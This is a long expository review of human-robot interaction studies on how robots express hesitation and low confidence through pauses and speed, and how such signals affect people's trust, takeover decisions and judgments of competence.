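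Participants rated the back-off 4.48 out of 5 for being understandable, but the experimenters had explained it to them beforehand. The study can therefore guide the design of the signal for people who already know what it means. Most participants were young people on a university campus, and the robot was virtual, so they did not have to physically pass it.

### A chair that asks to get past

So far the robot has given way to the person. In *I Get It Already!* (2017), Knight, Lee and colleagues tried the opposite with the ChairBot, a wooden IKEA chair mounted on a robotic vacuum cleaner. They imagined rooms where the furniture rearranges itself and a chair sometimes needs a person to step aside. In an improvisation workshop, 14 people pushed chairs around and acted out ways a chair could ask someone to move. The participants settled on moving forward and back, which they thought clear but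 rather aggressive, and turning from side to side, which they thought more polite. The researchers compared these motions with a plain pause.

In the experiment, 28 people each did three 90-second word searches at a high table about a metre from a wall. During each one, the chair came up and made one of the three gestures, in random order, while a hidden operator steered it from the next room. The question was whether the person would move to let it through. The paper's abstract puts the share who did at slightly less than half, but its own counts give 17 of 84 trials, or 20%. The share depended heavily on the gesture and on how many the person had already seen:

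| Trial | Pause | Side to side | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Second | 20% | 44% | 0% |
| Third | 25% | 60% | 10% |

When people first encountered the chair, they moved only for the forward-and-back gesture. Those who saw one of the other gestures thought the chair wanted their attention or was offering them a seat. Later the pattern reversed. By then many had watched the chair get through, sometimes by squeezing past people who hadn't moved, and they knew what it was trying to do. Knight and colleagues conclude that people who have understood the request prefer a milder reminder and may resent a pushy one. This fits the ratings, in which participants found the pause the most polite gesture and the forward-and-back gesture the rudest. One said it felt as if the robot was "charging" at them.

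Each percentage is based on only eight to ten people and is therefore imprecise, although the interaction between gesture and trial was statistically significant (p = 0.013). Noise also made the gestures harder to compare. The vacuum cleaner's motors whined when it turned, and participants rated the side-to-side gesture, which was meant to be polite, the most abrupt of the three.

Kobayashi and Yamada's miniature robot made much the same movement in front of a paper cup, and none of the five people who saw it first helped. The chair got a better response on first viewing, perhaps because the participant was the obstacle and didn't have to work out what was in the way. But a short reverse can now be read in two ways. At a doorway it is supposed to mean that the person may go first, while the chair got people to clear the way by reversing and then advancing again. An onlooker can't tell which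 signal the robot is giving until it either stays back or comes forward again.

Research on this continued at the Technical University of Munich, where a project from 2021 to 2024 explored motion sequences that robots could plan to settle conflicts over space with passersby.

### Giving way and being unsure

People hesitate for reasons besides giving way. They may be softening a commitment, as *Dance2Hesitate* notes, or they may be unsure. Moon's 2017 thesis describes hesitation as a gesture people naturally use to express uncertainty, and *Anatomy of Uncertainty* discusses both of Moon's designs as ways to communicate a robot's uncertainty. Yet in a resource conflict, the robot may hesitate without being uncertain about where the part is, how to grasp it or what to do with it afterwards.

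With the Negotiative Hesitation Generator, the robot may not know what the person will do next, and it waits to see whether they take the part or leave it. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the 2012 profile or the back-off, where the robot has already yielded its turn. None of these movements indicates how likely the robot is to succeed at the task.

The difference matters most when the same arm might pause for either reason. Suppose it pauses over a tray because it cannot identify which of two similar screws is the right one. A co-worker who has learned that a pause means "after you" will take a screw instead of pointing to the one the arm needs.

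## Low-confidence warnings, trust and takeover, 2013–2016

An arm that pauses because it cannot tell two screws apart is giving a warning, whether or not its co-worker understands it. *Expressing Certainty of a Mobile Robot with Artificial Subtle Expressions* (Terada, Yamada and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot designed to give such a warning by turning slowly towards a person before offering advice it was unsure of. The Japanese group included Kobayashi and Yamada, who had earlier made a miniature robot shuffle in front of paper cups. Around the same time, researchers in the United States and the Netherlands were studying how warnings and signs of low confidence affected people's trust in a robot and their readiness to take over. The American robot showed its confidence on a display rather than through movement, but its operators could switch its autonomy on and off, so the experiments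 measured takeover directly.

### A slow turn before doubtful advice

An *artificial subtle expression* is a small, simple signal that a machine adds to its main message to show an internal state, much as a person's tone of voice can show doubt. The first versions used sounds and lights. In *Artificial Subtle Expressions*, Komatsu, Yamada and colleagues had a robot make a suggestion and then play either a flat tone or one that fell in pitch. They expected people to take the falling tone as a sign that the robot was less confident in its suggestion.

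In the version with movement, the signal comes before the advice, so the listener already has a reason to be cautious on hearing it. In *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013), a conference poster on the same slow turn, the researchers say they wanted a practical and inexpensive method. A robot that can already turn needs no extra hardware for it. The poster also cites research on *microslips*, the tiny false starts people make in everyday actions, such as starting to reach for one cup and ending up at another.

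A robot can express hesitation by waiting before it turns and by turning slowly. Terada and colleagues treated the delay and the slow motion as separate variables and found that the delay contributed significantly more to the expression.

The effects of a delay and a slow turn are hard to separate completely, because a slow turn also makes the advice arrive later. If a normal turn takes one second, a robot that waits two seconds before turning gives its advice after three seconds, and so does a robot that starts at once but turns at a third of the normal speed. If only the total wait mattered, both robots would look equally unsure. The result suggests that standing still conveys more doubt than moving slowly, unless the delay in the experiment added more time than the slow turn did.

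Observers in Patel and colleagues' study took slow hand movements as a sign of low confidence, without knowing how long each decision had taken. People can therefore judge confidence from movement speed alone, but when they can also see how long a decision takes, that time may influence their judgment more than speed does.

Robots sometimes delay by accident, for instance while they plan a movement or wait for a network. A robot that uses delay to express doubt therefore has to answer promptly whenever it is sure, or people will mistake ordinary computing time for doubt.

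According to Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), the 2013 study found that posture and movement speed influenced how confident the robot seemed. These results do not establish that people accepted less of the doubtful advice. To show that the signal is useful, an experiment would have to compare how often people reject advice after a hesitant turn and after a prompt one, and check that the rejected advice was more often wrong. People who see that the robot is unsure may still follow its advice because they have no better idea. Maehigashi and Yamada also mention a 2016 experiment by Romat and colleagues, in which people responded more quickly when a robot's head gestures conveyed its limitations during a shared task.

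### Operators who could take back control

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied people operating a mobile robot remotely. The robot's confidence was shown by an indicator on the operator's screen, not by slowing down or hesitating. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to a confidence signal, but not whether they would recognize one in the robot's movement.

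Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018) describe the task in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. The robot drove through a course of boxes. Each box had a written label, such as "turn right" or "U turn", which the operator could read through the robot's camera, and a square barcode that the robot was supposedly reading. In the autonomous mode the robot appeared to choose its own turns, and in the other mode the operator decided. The robot actually followed a course that the experimenters had fixed in advance, and its "failures" only looked like misread barcodes.

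This staging let the researchers control exactly when the robot failed. It also means the robot had no real uncertainty to display, so the researchers created any match between the indicator and the errors.

*Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, lists the operators' tasks. They had to keep the robot on the correct path without hitting anything, finish quickly and carry out secondary tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did. Operators who drove the whole course by hand would have had less attention for their other tasks, but those who never checked the labels would not have noticed when the robot took a wrong turn.

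The robot's reliability either stayed steady throughout the run or dropped for a while near the beginning, in the middle or towards the end. In an early experiment in the series, operators filled in a trust questionnaire after each run, and their trust was lowest when the drop had come in the middle or at the end. In later experiments, operators also pressed buttons at intervals during the run to report that their trust had gone up or down.

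From the button presses, Desai and colleagues found that early drops in reliability reduced trust, a loss that questionnaires given after the run did not reveal. They also found that trust has inertia, meaning it lags behind changes in the robot's performance.

A questionnaire given after a run can miss trust that was lost and regained along the way. Suppose a run has twelve prompts, trust starts at zero, and each press moves it by one point. One operator meets the unreliable stretch early, loses a point at each of the second, third and fourth prompts, and regains a point at each of the eighth, tenth and twelfth. Another has no trouble until the last three prompts and loses a point at each. The first operator ends at zero and the second at −3, so a questionnaire would detect only the second operator's loss. Over the whole run, however, the first operator's trust averaged −1.75 and the second's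 −0.5. Yanco's slides similarly plot real-time trust as the area under the curve of trust over time.

The timing matters for takeover because an operator decides during the run whether to intervene. Someone whose trust is slow to recover may keep steering by hand long after the robot has become reliable again, and a questionnaire at the end could easily miss this.

### Better switching without a change in trust

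To find out what the confidence indicator added, the researchers compared 12 operators who did not have one with 16 who did. Half of the 16 had a *semantic* indicator, whose symbols carry a meaning of their own, and the other half had a non-semantic one. Yanco summarises the effects like this:

| Measure | With the confidence indicator |
|---|---|
| Trust | No difference |
| Choice of when to use autonomy | Better |
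| Switching between modes | More frequent |
| Workload | Higher |

Desai and colleagues' main finding was that feedback changed how operators allocated control, independently of trust. The usual reason for telling people about a robot's limits is to correct their trust, but an operator can take over at one particular box without losing faith in the robot, simply because they see that it is unsure there. Trust that changes slowly is a poor guide to a decision that comes up every few seconds, and an indicator lets the operator make that decision without waiting for their trust to change.

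An age difference between the groups seriously weakens the comparison. The operators without the indicator were 37 years old on average, and those with it were 22. Younger people might switch modes more readily regardless of the indicator, and 28 operators are too few to separate the two effects. Groups this small could also easily miss a moderate difference in trust. According to a summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, status feedback can improve trust in a robot but gives the operator more work. The summary may differ from the slides because the project included several experiments. Both report that feedback raised workload, and Yanco advises giving it only while the robot is failing.

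Trust may also have been hard to change because it depended on other factors. The team's preceding study, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), found that drops in reliability affected both people's trust and when and how often they switched modes. It also found that people's trust was tied more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

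### Warnings after the mistake

In the 2012 study, the robot instead played an audio message straight after each wrong turn, announcing how many there had been so far and what penalty they carried. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues re-examined the data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* to see whether these messages made people switch modes. Mostly they did not, as only 39 of the 400 switches in runs where reliability dropped followed a warning. The share was similar whether the drop came early (8.8%), in the middle (9.4%) or late (11.7%).

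Kaniarasu's team looked for signs of lost trust that a robot could observe for itself, without interrupting people with a survey. They tested how long after the latest warning a person switched, and how many warnings had accumulated by then. Among people who switched after a warning, those who had received more warnings trusted the robot less (correlation −0.40) and responded more slowly to the latest one (correlation 0.475). The researchers' explanation is that people stop paying attention to an alarm that keeps going off.

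People who received more warnings trusted the robot less but spent more of their time in the autonomous mode (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people cannot tell its mistakes from their own and settle for whichever mode is easier. A simpler possibility is that heavy use of autonomy caused the warnings, because an operator who leaves an unreliable robot in charge will see more wrong turns and so hear more warnings.

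A message that arrives after a wrong turn can only help prevent the next one, and only if errors come in clusters, as they did during these drops in reliability. A hesitation comes before the action, when someone can still intervene.

*Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) proposed measures of how well an operator's trust follows the robot's performance from moment to moment. By these measures, trust is misaligned when an operator reports that it is growing while the robot takes wrong turns, or that it is still falling while the robot drives perfectly. An average over the run can hide both errors because they cancel out. The measures would also let a designer check whether an indicator had brought trust closer to performance, even if average trust stayed the same.

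### Trembling and warning gestures

*A Shaky Foundation for Trust*, a master's thesis by van den Brule (2010), examined how a social robot's performance and style of movement affect people's trust and behaviour. Van den Brule and other Dutch researchers developed the idea in a 2014 paper. They accepted that people judge a robot's trustworthiness largely by how well it does its task, but argued that its behavioural style can matter too. They varied this style by making the robot's movements either smooth or trembling.

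According to *Human-Robot Trust* (2013), a student thesis that followed up these experiments before they were published, smoothness made a difference when participants watched videos of the robot but not when they met it in an immersive virtual environment. The thesis also examined whether the length of the task could explain this. Another explanation may be that people watching a video have little to go on except the robot's motion, while people who share a space with it have other things to attend to.

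Lewis and colleagues report a similar discrepancy in studies of emergency evacuation. In a simulation, people rated unreliable guide robots as less trustworthy and were less inclined to follow them. In a campus building, people followed a real robot during a staged fire emergency even though it had just led them to a waiting room by a roundabout route. Those who had rated it a poor guide followed it too. A cue that lowers trust in a video may therefore not change what people do when the robot is in front of them.

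Trembling may also not reflect how well a robot is doing. A robot that trembles all the time will look less trustworthy even when it is doing well. This could correct an inflated opinion of the robot, but it wouldn't help people decide when to step in. For that, the robot would have to start trembling when it was about to do badly.

In 2016, Van den Brule and colleagues reported two experiments on gestures that warn of a robot's poor performance. The gestures predicted poor performance for some participants but not for others. Participants rated the robot with predictive gestures as more trustworthy, understandable and reliable. Those who had learned the connection also took preventive action straight after a gesture, which limited the damage from the robot's mistakes.

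This is better evidence for the value of a movement cue than the earlier experiments on hesitation provided, because the researchers varied whether the gesture was accurate and measured how people responded. As in the American experiments, though, the researchers set the link between signal and failure themselves and participants had to learn it, so a visitor seeing the gesture for the first time would have had no reason to act.

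A robot can gain trust by announcing its failures. Lewis and colleagues describe earlier findings that faults need not reduce trust in an automated system when people know about them beforehand. They suggest that this knowledge makes relying on the system less risky, so predictability may matter as much as reliability. For example, someone who knows when a robot is likely to drop things can safely let it carry them at other times.

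### When a warning is worth acting on

A warning's usefulness depends on two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of failures that the robot warns about beforehand, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of successes that also follow a warning. A robot that hesitates before every action has a hit rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%, so its hesitation doesn't help people predict when it will fail.

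Here is an invented example. A robot attempts a task 100 times and would fail 20 times if left alone. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, which gives these counts:

| | Robot warns | Robot does not warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Would succeed | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

After a warning, the chance of failure is 16 in 24, or 67%. Without a warning, it is 4 in 76, or about 5%. A person who ignored the warnings would estimate it at 20% every time.

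Suppose that taking over costs one minute of the person's time and always prevents the failure. The person could always trust the robot, always take over, or take over only after a warning. Which choice wastes the least time depends on how long it takes to put a failure right:

| Time lost per failure | Always trust | Always take over | Take over on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 min | 100 min | 28 min |
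| 5 minutes | 100 min | 100 min | 44 min |
| 30 minutes | 600 min | 100 min | 144 min |

The last column adds the 24 minutes spent on takeovers to the time lost in the four failures that came without warning. If each failure wastes five minutes, following the warnings saves more than half the time. If each wastes only one minute, letting the robot fail is better, because a person following the warnings would spend eight minutes on false alarms. If each wastes half an hour, even four failures without warning are too many, so the person should do the whole job.

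If each failure loses L minutes, following the warnings loses 24 + 4L minutes in total, always trusting the robot loses 20L and always taking over loses 100. Following the warnings therefore loses the least time when L is between 1.5 and 19. Always trusting is better below that range, and always taking over is better above it.

A robot that warned at random before half of all attempts would catch 10 of the 20 failures and interrupt 40 of the 80 successes. If each failure takes five minutes and the person follows every warning, the takeovers would take 50 minutes and the remaining failures another 50. The total of 100 minutes is the same as for always trusting the robot or always taking over. Van den Brule's participants whose robot made unpredictive gestures were in much the same position, and would have gained nothing by reacting to the gestures.

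A designer can usually trade one kind of error for the other. A robot that estimates its own chance of failure can warn whenever the estimate passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold catches 19 of the 20 failures but gives 40 false alarms. If each failure loses five minutes, following the warnings takes 64 minutes in total, which is worse than the 44 minutes with the higher threshold. If each failure loses half an hour, the total is 89 minutes, which is better than both the higher threshold and taking over every time. The right amount of hesitation depends on how serious a failure would be as well as on how unsure the robot is.

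Meyer's theory of alarms, as Lewis and colleagues explain it, distinguishes two habits that are often lumped together as "trust". *Compliance* is responding when the alarm sounds, and false alarms reduce it. *Reliance* is leaving the system alone while the alarm is silent, and misses reduce it. In one experiment with uncrewed aircraft, a higher rate of false alarms was associated with poorer performance on a monitoring task, and a higher rate of misses with poorer performance on a simultaneous inspection task. The researchers also looked for a split between compliance and reliance in reaction times but did not find one. In a similar experiment with ground vehicles, false alarms did more harm to people who considered themselves good at controlling their attention, and misses did more harm to those who did not.

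The figures in the example assume that the person acts on every warning. If they act on only half of the 24, and heed true and false ones equally, they prevent 8 failures and let 12 happen. If each failure takes five minutes, the total rises from 44 minutes to 72. Accurate warnings can therefore lose much of their benefit when people don't act on them. This might happen with Kaniarasu's operators, who responded more slowly once the warnings had piled up. Later research examined how people respond to a robot's account of its own ability. For instance, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) used an online navigation task to study trust and performance.

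The example also leaves out the effort of watching for the signal. If each failure wastes five minutes, following the warnings saves 56 minutes over 100 attempts, so the saving disappears once checking for a warning takes about 34 seconds per attempt. A glance at an indicator takes far less time, but Yanco's operators were already steering and doing secondary tasks, and the indicator added to their load. A hesitating arm might need less attention, since people working beside it are often watching it anyway. It would not have helped Yanco's operators much, because they saw the course through the robot's own camera.

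## Reading confidence from the timing of a movement, 2017

A designer who wants an arm to warn people by hesitating needs to know which timings look like doubt. Two groups presented work on this at the same conference in March 2017. Zhou and colleagues varied the timing of a handover and modelled what viewers concluded from it, although their arm was not uncertain about anything. In *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, Hough and Schlangen (2017) described a robot that was often unsure what a person had asked for. The less sure it was, the more slowly it moved and the longer it waited.

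### Twenty timings of one handover

In the videos that Zhou and colleagues made, a six-jointed arm carried a cup from a table to the point where a person would take it, always along the same path. The researchers expected random timings to look uniformly erratic, so they combined three factors instead:

- the overall speed, slow or fast;
- the pattern of speed changes, which was none, speeding up, slowing down, slow–fast–slow or fast–slow–fast;
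- a full stop along the way, or no stop.

This gave 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 timings. Each of 61 people recruited through Mechanical Turk watched eight of them, picked at random, and answered open questions about how the robot moved the cup, which adjectives suited it and what was in the cup. The researchers avoided rating scales at this stage because asking about energy, for example, would have prompted viewers to look for it. Hardly anyone mentioned energy or dominance, which earlier studies had found by asking about them directly.

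Many viewers called the motion smooth and natural, or jerky and mechanical, but the largest group of adjectives concerned care and doubt, such as "careful", "deliberate", "hesitant" and "indecisive". The researchers divided these into words that suggest an able robot and words that suggest an inept one, but admitted that the two were hard to separate. To distinguish them, the team then measured competence separately from confidence. The most common guesses about the cup's contents were "water" and "nothing", which suggested that timing might also affect how heavy the cup seemed.

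### What pauses and speed changed

In the next experiment, 40 people watched four versions of the handover, slow and fast, each with and without a pause. They rated the robot's competence, confidence and disposition (negative to positive), the naturalness of its motion and the weight of the cup, all on seven-point scales. The researchers expected higher speed to improve every impression and make the cup seem lighter, and a pause to do the opposite. About half of that turned out to be right:

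| Viewers' impression | Effect of a pause | Effect of higher speed |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Lower (F = 65.81) | No significant effect |
| Confidence | Lower (F = 45.60) | Higher (F = 10.79) |
| Disposition | More negative (F = 24.08) | No significant effect |
| Naturalness | Lower (F = 68.01) | No significant effect |
| Weight of the cup | No significant effect | Lighter (F = 19.97) |

F is the ratio of the variation a factor accounts for to the variation left over, so a larger value means a clearer effect. The published degrees of freedom are slightly too high for 40 people rating four videos each, so the F values are approximate, but the effects of pausing are too large for this to matter much.

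Viewers commented that the pausing robot seemed to be "planning", unsure of something or trying to locate something. Speed affected how sure the robot looked but had little effect on how capable it looked. Cha and colleagues had found much the same when they doubled the speed of a robot fetching a meal.

A pause can have several causes, and the results for weight help narrow them down. Moving slowly made the robot look less confident but also made its cup look heavier, so a watcher can't tell whether the robot is unsure or the cup is heavy. A pause made the robot look less confident without making the cup look heavier, so it is a more specific sign of a lack of knowledge than slowness is, at least when the arm is already carrying the object.

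Another experiment with 40 people compared the four patterns in which the speed changed. Zhou and colleagues combined the ratings from both experiments and found that more changes of speed made the robot look less competent and less confident and its motion less natural, again with almost no effect on ratings of weight. Among the four patterns, viewers rated slowing down best on everything except weight. They rated it significantly more natural than each of the others. On competence, it differed significantly only from slow–fast–slow, which was rated worst. On confidence, fast–slow–fast was rated worst.

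The low score for slow–fast–slow is odd, since an ordinary human reach also speeds up and then brakes. Slowing down probably did well because it happened as the robot approached the handover, which gave viewers a reason for it other than doubt. They often explained that the robot was slowing to hand over the object more smoothly.

### A model of what the watcher infers

These results describe a handful of timings, but a robot that plans its own motion also needs to predict how people will interpret untested ones. Zhou and colleagues proposed an observer model to make these predictions. It assumes that people see the robot as balancing speed against knowledge.

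The robot is trying to estimate a quantity, such as the position of a target. The *precision* of its estimate is one divided by the variance, or spread. The robot begins with precision τ₀, which the watcher can't see. τ₀ = 1 stands for high confidence and τ₀ = 0.5 for low confidence.

As the robot moves, it keeps making observations. Under the standard rule for combining such estimates, called a Kalman filter, the precision of each observation simply adds to the total, so more time means higher final precision, τf. The watcher expects the robot to choose a timing with a low cost:

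cost = kT + 1/τf

Here T is the duration, 1/τf is the variance that remains at the end, and k sets how much a second of delay matters compared with that variance. An unsure robot has more reason to take its time, because extra observations reduce its variance more. Adding 0.2 to a precision of 1 lowers the variance from 1 to 0.83, while adding 0.2 to a precision of 0.5 lowers it from 2 to 1.43, a drop more than three times as large.

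That much explains why speed looks confident, but it does not explain pauses. In the experiment, the videos with a pause lasted as long as those without, so the robot would have made the same number of observations in both. The researchers fixed this by assuming that a robot observes better when it moves slowly, and best when it is still:

τf = τ₀ + Σ Δt × τobs / (1 + r × |v|)

The sum runs over the segments of the movement. Δt is the duration of a segment, v is the robot's speed during it, τobs is the precision the robot gains per second when still, and r sets how quickly that gain falls as speed increases.

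Real robots don't always choose the cheapest timing, and watchers don't expect them to. The model makes cheaper timings more likely without ruling out the rest:

P(timing | τ₀) ∝ exp(−λ × cost)

A large λ means the watcher expects the robot to stay close to the optimal timing, while λ = 0 would make every timing equally likely. The watcher then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into a belief about τ₀. A robot could also use the model to find the timing that makes a chosen state look most probable.

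### A worked example

Suppose an arm has to turn 2 radians in 4 seconds, and the watcher considers two timings. The arm can turn at a constant 0.5 radians per second, or turn at 1 radian per second for a total of 2 seconds and stand still for the other 2. The watcher initially thinks τ₀ = 1 (sure) and τ₀ = 0.5 (unsure) are equally likely. The values r = 100 and λ = 12.9 come from the paper, and τobs = 0.1 is illustrative.

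| | Constant speed | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Precision gained | 4 × 0.1/51 = 0.008 | 2 × 0.1/101 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.202 |
| Final variance if sure | 1/1.008 = 0.992 | 1/1.202 = 0.832 |
| Final variance if unsure | 1/0.508 = 1.969 | 1/0.702 = 1.425 |

Both timings take 4 seconds, so the kT part of the cost is the same and cancels out. Multiplying each variance by 12.9 gives the exponents. To get probabilities, the watcher divides each timing's weight by the total weight of the two timings for that state:

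- P(constant | sure) = e^(−12.80) / (e^(−12.80) + e^(−10.73)) = 0.112, which leaves 0.888 for the pause.
- P(constant | unsure) = e^(−25.40) / (e^(−25.40) + e^(−18.38)) = 0.0009, which leaves 0.9991 for the pause.

Because the two states were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule only has to compare these numbers:

- After constant speed, P(sure) = 0.112 / (0.112 + 0.0009) = 0.99.
- After a pause, P(sure) = 0.888 / (0.888 + 0.9991) = 0.47.

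Dividing by the total is essential because a sure robot ends with a lower variance whatever it does. A watcher who compared the raw weights would be more than 99.9% certain that the robot was sure in both cases.

The pause barely changes the watcher's estimate, from 0.5 to 0.47. Constant speed provides nearly all the information. Pausing adds no time in this example, so even a confident robot would usually pause, and one that doesn't must be very confident. People don't seem to reason quite this way about an arm that moves smoothly.

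The result changes if the watcher also considers a quick timing, with the arm turning at 1 radian per second and finishing in 2 seconds. Duration now matters, and with the paper's value of k = 0.6 the beliefs become:

| Timing | P(sure), two timings considered | P(sure), three timings considered |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, 2 s | – | 0.50 |
| Constant speed, 4 s | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| With a pause, 4 s | 0.47 | 0.006 |

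With three timings, the model matches the experiment much better, because slowness lowers apparent confidence a little and a pause lowers it a lot. But the same 4-second motion now looks slightly unsure instead of almost certainly sure, only because the watcher can imagine a faster one. A robot using the model would have to guess which alternatives people have in mind, because the formula doesn't specify them.

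### How far to trust the model

Zhou and colleagues tried ten values for each of r, k and λ, from 0.01 to 100, and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with viewers' average confidence ratings. The best values were r = 100, k = 0.6 and λ = 12.9, which gave a correlation of 0.86. To check whether a model this flexible could fit any data, they repeated the procedure on random numbers and got an average correlation of 0.3.

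The correlation is based on only eight conditions, four from each experiment, and the researchers used the same eight to choose the three parameters. The random data show that the model can't fit just any data, but not that it beats a simpler rule, such as counting every pause as doubt. The fitted r is the largest value the researchers allowed, so a larger one might have fitted better. With r = 100, an arm turning at 1 radian per second gains about a hundredth of the precision it would gain by standing still, so the fitted model roughly measures how long the arm stops.

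The formula for τf also ignores order. It adds up the time spent at each speed, so an arm that slows down gets the same score as one that speeds up in mirror image, and a pause at the start counts the same as a pause just before the handover. Viewers' comments about slowing to hand over the cup suggest that people care where in the movement a change happens.

The team fitted similar models for the other two impressions, weight and naturalness. In the weight model, the watcher expects the robot to limit the cup's momentum, so a slow cup seems heavy (correlation 0.93, against 0.18 for random data). The researchers preferred this to a model based on the effort in the robot's joints, because that model would have made pauses affect how heavy the cup seemed, and in the ratings they didn't. In the naturalness model, the watcher expects the robot to avoid jerky motion (0.90, against 0.29).

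The researchers did not test any of these models by using it to generate a new timing and showing the result to people. They wrote that a good correlation doesn't guarantee useful motion and named this test as their main next step.

### Later tests of timing

In the closest follow-up, *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, Zhou and Dragan (2018) had an arm generate happy, sad and hesitant motions for tasks it had not trained on. They showed a person pairs of motions and asked which looked more hesitant, rather than deriving hesitation from a theory of what the robot knows. Fifteen such choices were enough to train a cost function, a formula that scores motions so that a planner can search for the best one. They trained one version on hand-designed features and another as a small neural network.

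Both versions worked. Sixty people rated the generated motions as expressing the intended style better than plain ones, and another 30 could identify the styles more reliably. This tested generated motion but not the precision model, and it didn't isolate timing because the planner could also change the path. In the hand-designed version, the arm expressed hesitancy by keeping its hand low and close to its base, much as it did for sadness.

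The two versions also differed in timing. In the hand-designed version, the hesitant arm started quickly and slowed down near the goal. Viewers in 2017 had found this pattern the most confident of those that changed speed. In the neural network's version, the arm started slowly and then sped up, and viewers chose this version more often as the most hesitant.

Slowing down can look hesitant in other settings too. Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, had 111 people share a workspace with an arm that either slowed down or sped up as it avoided them. On a four-point scale from confident to hesitant, people rated the arm about 2.5 on average when it slowed and 2.2 when it sped up (p < 0.001). They also found the slowing arm weaker and more fragile. The distance it kept from them made little difference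 to these impressions, and neither distance nor the change in speed affected how demanding they found the task. Designers can't assume that deceleration always means the same thing, because an arm that slows before a handover is reaching its destination, while one that slows in front of a person seems unsure how to respond to them.

*Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025) came closer to repeating the 2017 experiment. A small arm moved a board-game piece along a fixed path, and the researchers changed the speed or the length of a stop in one phase at a time. Ten people watched the arm in person and then on video. In person, a faster approach made the arm look more confident, but the effect was significant only at a lenient 10% level. The arm seemed more intelligent when it stopped for 2 seconds before lifting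 the piece than when it stopped for 0.2 seconds (p < 0.05). This suggests that people sometimes interpret a robot's pause as thinking.

However, the evidence for that is thin. Tashiro and colleagues compared six altered motions with the original on seven measures, which makes 42 tests. If timing had no effect, about two of these would still come out significant at the 5% level, and two did when people watched the real arm. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* supports the original result about pauses more strongly, since its viewers judged an arm more confident when its pauses were shorter. Kwon and colleagues also varied speed in 2018, to show what a failed robot had been attempting.

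### A robot that slows down when it is unsure

Zhou's arm followed timings that the researchers had prepared, so its pauses contained no information about the robot. Hough and Schlangen worked with PentoRob, a robot that has to act on unreliable input. It is a motorised frame that moves an electromagnet over a table and picks up puzzle pieces. A person tells it in German which piece to take and where to put it. The speech recogniser gets about one word in five wrong, and the camera confuses some pieces and colours. PentoRob has no voice or face, so it can express doubt only through the way it carries out the task.

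Choosing a piece works like this:

1. After each word, the program updates the probability that the person means each piece on the table.
2. It subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. This difference is its evidence for the leading piece.
3. Once the evidence reaches 0.05, the arm sets off, without waiting for the end of the sentence. Its speed is proportional to its confidence, which is the average of the evidence behind its decisions so far.
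4. Above the piece, it waits for 3 × (1 − evidence) seconds before picking it up.
5. If the person objects, it drops that choice and looks for another.

If the most likely piece has a probability of 0.40 and the second most likely has 0.30, the evidence is 0.10 and the arm waits 2.7 seconds. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, it waits 0.45 seconds. The wait helps even people who don't recognise it as doubt, because it gives them more time to say "no" when the robot is more likely to be wrong.

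For comparison, the researchers used a version that always moved at the same top speed and waited 1.5 seconds. It revealed its uncertainty only when it changed course after a correction. Twelve students watched videos of both versions placing eight pieces each. After every piece, they rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had understood its task and how confident it was in its decisions. One student was excluded for misunderstanding the instructions, which left 11.

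Hough and Schlangen then compared these ratings with the values the robot had logged. Confidence was the average described above. Understanding measured efficiency. It was 1 if the robot went straight from the request to the agreed piece, and 0.5 if one correction doubled the number of steps.

| Correlation between ratings and the robot's own values | Speed and waiting vary | Constant speed and wait |
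|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.921 | 0.841 |
| Confidence | 0.726 | 0.398 |

As the researchers had predicted, viewers could judge understanding well with either version, since they could hear the person's corrections and see the robot change its mind. Confidence was much easier to judge when the robot varied its speed and waiting time (p < 0.01). The robot's own confidence accounted for about 53% of the variation in the ratings with this movement signal and 16% without it. Viewers had therefore recognised degrees of real uncertainty in the robot.

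The experiment was small, and the analysis treats 88 ratings as independent although they come from 11 people judging the same eight clips. The two versions also appeared in different recordings, so chance differences in how the robot handled particular words may have affected the comparison.

When the robot was waiting to hear where to put a piece, its evidence stayed at 1 until four seconds after its last action, then fell steadily to 0.05 at ten seconds. Slow movement towards a box therefore reflected how long the robot had been waiting, not how clearly it had heard the number. The robot's confidence had a better basis when it was choosing pieces, but the study does not report whether it made more mistakes when its confidence was low. Patel and colleagues did check this in people, and found that observers' guesses about confidence distinguished correct from incorrect decisions better than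 chance, though not as well as the decision-makers' own ratings.

### The cost of looking unsure

A pause that accurately signals a robot's uncertainty can still mislead people about its competence. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, pausing lowered ratings of competence even more clearly than ratings of confidence, although the arm completed the same movement every time. An arm that pauses over two similar screws may fit the screw perfectly once it has identified the right one. If a co-worker mistakes the pause for clumsiness and does the job by hand, the pause has caused under-reliance.

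It is fair to see a robot as somewhat less competent when it doesn't know which screw to take, because it is then more likely to take the wrong one. It is a mistake to extend that judgement to everything else the robot does.

Hough and Schlangen note that designers may hide a robot's doubt, making it seem to understand more than it does, to keep the conversation smooth. Users then don't find out how badly the robot has misunderstood them, so they can't correct it. The study compared how closely viewers' ratings followed the robot's internal values, so it doesn't show whether the version that expressed doubt looked less capable overall.

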